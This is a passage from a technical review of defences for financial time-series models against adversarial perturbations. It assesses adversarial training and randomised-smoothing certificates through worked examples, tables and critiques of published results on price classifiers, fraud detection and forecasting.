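Adversarial training is the standard defence for image classifiers. According to Zeng and colleagues, handwritten-digit classifiers trained with PGD are still right more than 89% of the time under strong white-box attacks. Nehemya and colleagues tried something similar on their price classifiers by adding their universal perturbation to part of the training data, keeping the original labels, and retraining.

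When 40% of the retraining data contained the perturbation, the targeted fooling rate fell from over 90% to about 70%. Accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Nehemya and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to guess, and conclude that this kind of training is unsuitable for trading.

The fooling rate is again high even without an attack, because the original networks already output "up" on about half of clean windows. If the retrained network did too, adversarial training roughly halved the attack's influence, from converting at least 80% of "down" predictions to about 40%.

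But the network could also have got to 70% by becoming reluctant to output "up" at all. Those networks seem mostly to have copied the recent trend, so take the random-walk calculation that explained their accuracy, and suppose the attack tilts the trend enough to get an "up" on 92% of windows. A rule that demands a steeper rise before it outputs "up" can bring this down to 70% without learning anything about the attack:

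| | Ordinary trend rule | Reluctant trend rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" on clean windows | 50% | 19% |
| "Up" on attacked windows | 92% | 70% |
| Accuracy on clean windows | 68% | 62% |
| Accuracy on attacked windows | 56% | 65% |

The reluctant rule comes close to the reported results, but the attacker still controls about half of its predictions. An attacker who wanted "down" would find it easier to fool than before. Even if the attack stayed the same, the reluctant rule would be more accurate overall only if at least 40% of windows were under attack. The paper doesn't report how often the retrained network outputs "up" on clean data, which we would need to know to rule this explanation out.

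#### One known perturbation is not the worst case

Mądry and colleagues recompute the perturbations throughout training, whereas Nehemya and colleagues computed one perturbation against the original model and used it for both retraining and testing. As in their detector tests, the defender knew the perturbation and the attacker couldn't adapt.

The reported protection is probably overstated, since an attacker could compute a fresh perturbation against the retrained model. The conclusion that adversarial training doesn't suit trading rests on a single training procedure, which never solved the min–max problem, and on a label that a model can mostly predict by copying the trend. A better procedure might lose less accuracy, or it might lose more, because the model would have to withstand every perturbation within the budget.

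In the illustrative model of weak signals, even full min–max adversarial training would not improve robustness, because the ordinary classifier is already as robust as any other until the perturbation budget is so large that no classifier can do better than guessing.

Adversarial training can help only when some features are stronger than others. Suppose one feature has a mean of ±0.126, ten times that of the rest, and the model is trained against a perturbation budget of 0.05. The most robust weights are proportional to how far the size of each mean exceeds the budget, so the weak features, whose means fall below it, get no weight.

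| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 41.7% | 53.0% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy under attack by eleven. That trade-off is worthwhile only for a firm that expects to be attacked often. Retraining on one fixed perturbation can't show whether real market data contain such a feature.

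### Methods designed for time series

Some researchers have tried to improve adversarial training by changing how it measures the size of a perturbation. In *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (2022), Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, who also devised the DTW-based attack, propose RO-TS, a training method that uses a global alignment kernel. DTW uses only the best way of matching two series, whereas the kernel sums over all of them, so it changes smoothly as the series change and is easier to optimise. The number of possible matchings is enormous, but in their experiments a sample of 15% was enough, and larger samples only slowed training.

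The RO-TS experiments used the UCR archive and compared RO-TS with ordinary FGSM training and with a method that trains a network to give stable outputs under noise. None of the experiments involved trading, where teaching a model to ignore small shifts in time is as doubtful as measuring attacks with DTW.

The same difficulty affects a simpler method. In *Improving Robustness of time series classifier with Neural ODE guided gradient based data augmentation*, Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar (2019) fit a small network to the slope of each series, then add the slope to the series, up to a limit of 0.33 per reading. This gives roughly the series one step later, so the extra examples are slightly shifted copies with the old label. A market window may have a different label one step later. Another version takes the size of each change from the slope but its direction from the classifier's gradient.

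Sarkar and colleagues report large gains in accuracy under FGSM and BIM, with little or no loss on clean data. There was a lot of room for improvement, since BIM had cut the original network's accuracy from 100% to 0.4% on one of the eight datasets, which records heartbeats. However, they tested on altered series published by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, which were computed against the original network. The results therefore show that old attacks transfer less well to the new network, but the new network wasn't tested against an attack aimed at it.

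*Adversarial Robustness in Time Series Classification* (Alam, 2026), a poster presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, covers curriculum training (which usually means starting with weak attacks and strengthening them) and the resilience of recurrent networks. Any such resilience has to be checked with attacks computed on other models, because the LSTMs that Goldblum and colleagues attacked showed signs of gradient masking.

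#### Does lower error under attack mean more robustness?

Anand and Pappas come closer to the full min–max method, though their model is a forecaster. They first train it on clean data. They then repeatedly attack the current version, stopping each attack just before it would set off a detector, and fine-tune the model on the altered inputs with the correct targets. None of their data are financial. The table shows the mean absolute error before and after fine-tuning, with the difference in the last column.

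| Data | Clean error | Error under attack | Extra error due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

After adversarial training, the error under attack fell on all three datasets, but only the traffic model became noticeably more resistant to the attack, and its clean error rose by 6%. On river flow, the error added by the attack nearly doubled, and the total fell only because the model had become much better at forecasting clean data. On births, almost all of the improvement was also in the clean forecast.

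Anand and Pappas attribute the better clean forecasts to less overfitting. The extra training may also have helped, and fine-tuning a second copy on clean data for just as long would show how much. The 10% improvement they claim over ordinary adversarial training comes from a fourth dataset, on electricity use, and refers to error per unit of attack size. Total error under attack was higher with their method, 225 against 154, because the detector allowed larger attacks than the fixed limit did.

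### Financial tasks with a stronger signal

Fraud detection shows how adversarial training performs when the data contain more signal. Melo, Bravo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, trained a model on card payments made without the physical card (*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, 2023). On clean data, it catches 58% of fraudulent payments while flagging 1% of honest ones, whereas flagging payments at random at the same rate would catch 1% of the fraud.

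Their main idea would be useful in trading too. A fraudster can change the amount or time of a payment, or use a different stolen card, but cannot directly change the model's inputs, which include about 250 features computed from the payment history. So the attack alters the raw payment, and the training program updates the features to match. If payments on a card total $1,200 over the past hour, including the current payment of $100, cutting that payment to $50 lowers the total to $1,150. Some features would take too long to recompute in every round, so separate models estimate them. A trading firm could likewise alter raw prices and recompute its indicators, which would rule out the impossible combinations that arise when an attack changes each indicator separately.

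The budget is a cost instead of a distance. After interviewing fraud experts, Melo and colleagues gave each change a price on a scale where every change together costs 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Disguising the network connection | 3 |
| Disguising the location | 4 |
| Changing the time | up to 18 |
| Changing the amount | up to 26 |
| Using a new card number | 33 |
| Using an entirely different card | 49 |

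The model is a set of decision trees, which has no gradient to follow, so the attack tries changes one at a time and keeps the one that lowers the fraud score most. Each round of training attacks a sample of the fraudulent payments in the training set, updates the model on the altered payments, and then runs new attacks on the updated model. Training stops when the model's performance under those new attacks levels off.

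Adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks and kept the model better than guessing under the most aggressive ones. It also reduced performance on clean data by 4% to 7%. Models trained with a budget of 30, which excludes changing cards, resisted small attacks better than models trained with a larger budget against all attacks.

Giving up some accuracy for robustness is easier in fraud detection than in return prediction, for two reasons. The fraud signal is strong enough that a classifier is still useful after losing a few per cent of its accuracy. The attack also leaves the correct label unchanged, because a payment with a stolen card is still fraud when the thief spends less.

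*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that training on FGSM or PGD examples greatly improved the performance of peer-to-peer loan models under either attack. But one of its logistic regressions, trained on PGD examples, had an AUROC (higher is better) of 0.898 on clean loans and 0.948 on attacked ones. Since the attack improved the model's performance, the high score doesn't show that the model can withstand an effective attack.

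The likely explanation is that the perturbations came from a different model, probably the one trained on clean data. An attacker who knows the labels pushes good loans one way and bad loans the other. If those perturbations stay fixed while the model retrains, their direction reveals the label, and the model can learn to predict from it. The agreement between FGSM and PGD adds little evidence, since both produce the same perturbation on a linear model. The universal perturbation of Nehemya and colleagues doesn't reveal the label, because it is the same for every window.

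### Regulariser, security measure or both?

Adversarial training has been used for both regularisation and defence from the start. *DARD* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, describes the original version by Goodfellow and colleagues as a regularisation strategy similar in effect to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Mądry and colleagues then made it a defence against the strongest attack they could find.

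The right perturbation budget, ε, depends on whether adversarial training is meant to improve predictions or protect against attacks. Someone who wants better predictions tries several values and keeps the one that does best on clean validation data, as Feng and colleagues did. Someone who wants protection has to start from what an attacker could do, such as falsifying a price by 0.02% or placing $24,000 of orders. The two values need not match. Zhang and colleagues found that too large a budget harmed learning, but training with a smaller one does not limit what an attacker can do.

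Their scaling rule allows smaller changes to inputs with larger gradients, where an attacker could raise the loss most. Suppose two inputs of equal size have gradients of 4 and 1, and the budget is 0.1. The rule allows a change of only 0.025 to the first input and 0.1 to the second, so each adds about 0.1 to the loss. An attacker free to change both by 0.1 would add about 0.5 in total, mostly through the first input. The rule may be sensible for preventing overfitting, but it seems poorly suited to preparing a model for an attack.

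For market data, the evidence that adversarial training works as a regulariser is currently slightly stronger than the evidence that it defends against attacks. It has produced small gains in predicting the direction of daily prices and somewhat firmer gains in forecasting volume. These gains are consistent with the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when samples are small. There is little direct evidence that it protects return classifiers from attack. Feng and colleagues attacked a hidden layer, Nehemya and colleagues reused a known perturbation, and *RobustFTS* tested forecasters with adversarial training as only one part of a combined defence.

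The fraud model shows that adversarial training can provide real protection, but with a tradeoff. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) found a similar tradeoff in another financial task, where a neural network chooses trades to offset the risk of a position. The strategy trained against the larger of two attack budgets lost much less under heavy attack, but did worse when the data were clean or only slightly altered. A hedger might accept worse results in ordinary conditions for that protection, but a trader whose model is right only 52% of the time has very little accuracy to spare.

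## Can randomised smoothing guarantee a stable prediction?

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size will alter a prediction. The guarantee covers every attack within that limit, including ones not yet invented. But a stable prediction can still be wrong. On market data, the noise that smoothing needs may also hide the patterns the model has learned. There appears to be no published guarantee of this kind for a classifier of returns or order books.

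### How noisy votes give a radius

The standard method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from any trained classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g outputs whichever label f gives most often when random noise is added to the window x:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

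Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the window through f and note the most common label.
2. Run 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound p on the label's true share of the vote, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, output the label together with a radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

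With two labels, the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. No perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the prediction of g. A bound of 55% gives a radius of 0.13σ, and a bound of 99% gives 2.33σ. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over 25 readings, those radii allow 0.025σ and 0.47σ per reading.

The proof rests on overlap. Adding a perturbation δ to the window moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. It falls most when the boundary of f is a flat plane at right angles to δ, and even then the label keeps a share of

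Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible for someone who knows only the vote.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can include the code that computes indicators from prices. Adding noise to the raw prices then gives a guarantee about the raw prices. The guarantee also works when the trader sees only a tampered window. If the true window is within R of the received one, g gives both the same label.

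The theorem requires the same σ for every window. It doesn't cover noise scaled to recent volatility, as in *RobustFTS*, because tampered prices would also change σ.

### A stable vote can be wrong

The vote share p measures how consistently f gives the same label under noise, not how often that label is correct. In the earlier illustrative model of weak signals, which has 100 features and a clean accuracy of 55%, about 91% of the noisy copies of a typical window get the same label when σ is 0.5.

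Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At a radius of zero it equals the clean accuracy of g, and it never rises as r increases. A smoothed market model that is right 52% of the time therefore can't have a certified accuracy above 52% at any radius.

The table applies this to the weak-signal model, assuming enough votes to measure p exactly.

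| Radius r | Certified and correct | Certified and wrong | Correct share of certified predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 0.25 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 35.4% | 26.6% | 57.1% |
| 1.0 | 19.1% | 13.0% | 59.5% |

An attack that moves every feature by 0.1 has an L2 norm of 1.0. Certified accuracy at that radius is 19.1%, the same as the model's accuracy under that attack when the attacker knew the label. For about 13% of windows, the prediction is certified at that radius but wrong.

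A model that always outputs "up" has a certified accuracy of 50% at every radius. The weak-signal model's certified accuracy is lower than that at radii above 0.126, so choosing a market model by certified accuracy at a larger radius would mean choosing one that had learned nothing.

### More noise can drown the pattern

Cohen and colleagues show that when f is a linear classifier, g makes the same predictions as f, and R is exactly the distance from the window to the decision boundary. In the weak-signal model, a typical window is 0.68 from the boundary. Raising σ from 0.5 to 5 cuts the vote from 91% to 55%, but the radius stays at 0.68. A firm with a linear model can get the same certificate without noise by computing |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

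Smoothing can make a difference when the boundary is curved or jagged, but the noise can then also erase the pattern. Suppose f outputs "up" when a single reading is between −1 and 1, and "down" otherwise. This could be a rule that predicts a rise after a calm day. The table shows the results of smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies of a reading of 0, whose true distance from the boundary is 1.

| Noise σ | Largest radius the votes could certify | Vote for "up" | Radius certified |
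|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 100% | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 99.99% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 95.4% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 68.3% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 38.3% | None for "up" |

More noise raises the ceiling on the radius, but beyond a certain point the winning class's share of the vote falls faster than the ceiling rises. With σ at 2, g outputs "down" for every possible reading, so its predictions are perfectly stable but no longer reflect the pattern.

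Image classifiers show the same trade-off. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a model with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, their best model certified 12% and had a clean accuracy of 44%. Larger versions of the same photograph tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same content, whereas neighbouring returns have hardly any content in common.

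The falsified price feed of Nehemya and colleagues shows how much noise a market model might need. If each of the 25 closing prices changes by 0.02%, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.10%. Guaranteeing a stable prediction against this perturbation with a 99% vote requires noise of 0.043% on each price. Each one-minute return then has noise of about 0.061%, which is more than the 0.05% an ordinary share typically moves in a minute. With a 55% vote, each price would need noise of 0.8%.

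The base classifier also needs training on noisy windows, because it has to classify such windows in the vote. Cohen and colleagues train it with the same noise level they later use for certification.

### The cost in model calls

Certifying one small CIFAR-10 photograph took 15 seconds on a single graphics card, and an ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, both far too slow for a model that tracks an order book.

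Weak votes need many copies. If the true vote is 55%, it takes about 1,000 copies before the lower bound is likely to clear one half, and a 51% vote takes about 24,000. Even a unanimous vote of n copies can't certify an unlimited radius. At 99.9% confidence, the most it can support is

R = σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

or about 2.5σ for 1,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000.

A trader who wants the smoothed prediction but not a radius can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' model took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

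An attacker can exploit abstention. By nudging the window until the vote is close to even, they can make the model abstain without ever changing its label. The remedy is to certify a margin. To guarantee that the vote stays above 60%, the trader uses the smaller radius

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.6))

which is 2.07σ for a 99% vote. A 55% vote gives no such guarantee.

### Certificates for time series

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on classifiers in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*. They used six datasets from the UCR archive, none of which contains market data: one of sensor readings, three of motion recordings and two of simulated series. The guarantee covers any change to the series with an L2 norm below the radius.

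Their method is designed to make the vote more lopsided. During training, it sets a random 10% of each noisy series to zero. To certify a series, it passes each of 1,000 noisy copies through five fixed masks, averages the five outputs, and counts the result as one vote. Averaging reduces the random variation in the outputs, so fewer copies fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Each certificate takes 5,000 model calls, but training takes about as long as it does for a single network (275 seconds on one dataset, compared with 1,338 for an ensemble of five separate networks).

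The table shows results for InceptionTime, a convolutional network, on ChlorineConcentration, the hardest of the six datasets. The masked version here blanks out continuous stretches of the series.

| Noise σ | Accuracy, single network | Mean radius | Accuracy, masked ensemble | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.1% | 0.144 | 81.0% | 0.146 |
| 0.2 | 74.6% | 0.188 | 70.6% | 0.257 |
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.243 | 60.4% | 0.540 |
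| 1.6 | 54.8% | 3.228 | 54.5% | 3.752 |

At σ = 0.4, the ensemble more than doubled the radius at no cost in accuracy. The last row looks like the best result for robustness and is probably the least useful. With 1,000 copies, the radius can't go much beyond 2.5σ, or 4.0. A mean of 3.752 therefore implies nearly unanimous votes from a model that was wrong on 45% of the series. All three types of network ended up at about 55% accuracy with this much noise, which would fit models that mostly output the commonest label. (The mean radius can't be counting wrong predictions as zero, because 54.5% of 4.0 is only about 2.2.)

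Each series has 166 readings, so a radius of 0.144 allows a change of only 0.011 to each reading if the change is spread evenly. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues let their attacks change each reading by up to 0.1, nine times as much.

The noise reduces accuracy less when the series have clearer patterns. On SyntheticControl, a simulated dataset, the single network was still 98.7% accurate at σ = 1.6, with a mean radius of 1.182. On this dataset, the version of the masks shown above cut accuracy to 65.7%. The masks helped recurrent networks less, and Dong and colleagues advise using them with convolutional and attention-based networks.

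Smoothing also made actual attacks succeed less often. At σ = 0.4, PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 succeeded on 98% of ChlorineConcentration series against an undefended model, 55% against a smoothed one and 26% against the masked ensemble. With a budget of 1.0, the rates were 100%, 96% and 87%.

#### Forecasters

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends smoothing to forecasting models that take several related series as input. The attacker alters the past values of a few series but not the one being forecast. In the paper's motivating example, someone trades other shares to distort the forecast for one stock.

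A forecast is a number or a distribution, so a certificate can only limit how far an attack shifts it. When a classifier reads several shares at once, the L2 norm includes changes to every series, so the ordinary L2 certificate already covers indirect attacks, which alter one share's data to change the prediction for another.

#### Statistical features and stretched time

Belkhouja and Doppa derive a different kind of bound for deep time-series networks in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*. It limits how much summary statistics such as the mean can change. Reordering a window changes neither its mean nor its variance, so a guarantee stated in terms of those two statistics alone could hold only for a classifier that ignored the order of the returns.

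In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) offer the first certificate for dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance measure that counts a small shift in timing as a small change. The certificate covers anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold, but they leave extending it to classifiers for future work. They replace the score with its median over 1,000 noisy copies of the input, calculate an L2 radius r within which the decision can't change, and convert that into a DTW radius e.

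The conversion depends on how much the series varies. Let Δᵢ be the largest gap between reading i and any reading up to four steps away, S the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, and M the largest gap. Then

e = √(M² + r² − S²) − M if r > S, and e = 0 otherwise

The certificate is therefore zero unless the L2 radius r is large enough to cover the series' local ups and downs. It can work for slowly changing sensor data but looks hopeless for returns. If returns are independent with a standard deviation of 1, neighbouring returns typically differ by 1.4, so S is at least about 10 for a window of 50. With the default noise of 0.5 and 1,000 copies, r can't exceed about 1.2. Raising r above 10 would require noise at least four times as large as the returns.

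The method did well on some of its benchmarks. On one univariate dataset, an attack based on DTW cut the undefended detector's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, to 0.084. Under the same attack, an L2-certified detector scored 0.761 and the DTW-certified detector scored 0.948.

None of the benchmarks contains market data. The closest is a credit-card dataset, on which one detector had a non-zero certificate for 99.86% of inputs, meaning that small enough perturbations provably could not change those decisions. However, smoothing reduced the detector's F1-score from an already poor 0.192 to 0.003, leaving it nearly useless.

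#### Has anyone certified a market classifier?

The most likely exception to the lack of certificates for market models is a 2020 paper by Hui Li and colleagues, *Multivariate Financial Time-Series Prediction With Certified Robustness*, which Liu, Alpcan and colleagues cite. Its title refers only to prediction, so the model may or may not output labels. Dong and colleagues leave it out of their list of earlier uses of smoothing on time series, which has two papers on forecasting and the one on statistical features.

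### What would a trader want guaranteed?

A trader would probably rather know how much money an attacker needs than how large an L2 norm is. Smoothing can in principle provide that, because the noise doesn't have to be equal on every input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing that certify regions wider in some directions than in others. If input j gets noise of σⱼ, rescaling the inputs turns the two-label guarantee into

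Σ (δⱼ/σⱼ)² < Φ⁻¹(p)²

Suppose the inputs are the numbers of shares waiting at each price, and the share costs about $9, as Ford did in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments. Their attack on the plain neural network used about $24,000 of orders. To guarantee the prediction against any set of orders worth up to $24,000 in one snapshot of the book, the noise at each price needs a standard deviation of about 1,150 shares if 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, or about 21,000 if 55% do.

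The first figure is within reason, since those orders came to 0.4% of the shares in the book, which implies an average of roughly 30,000 shares at each price. But an order stays in the book. If it appears in all 100 snapshots of a *DeepLOB* window, the norm of the change is ten times as large, and so is the noise needed, at about 11,500 shares. A network could average away some of that noise across the snapshots, but nobody seems to have tested whether any useful signal would remain.

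Live trading also involves many predictions from overlapping data. In the feed attack, a false price stays in the window for 25 minutes, so the trader needs a certificate for each of the 25 predictions it affects. If every window has a radius of 0.10%, an attacker who changes each price by less than 0.02% can't alter any of those predictions. But a window with a close vote has a smaller radius, so its prediction may not have this guarantee, and the attacker can wait for such a window.

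Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being invalid, so a model that makes 390 predictions a day could issue an invalid certificate every two or three days. Reducing that chance requires more noisy copies of the input or a smaller radius.

Even a guarantee stated in dollars for every window could do harm when an order really moves the price, because the prediction would stay the same while the correct label changed.
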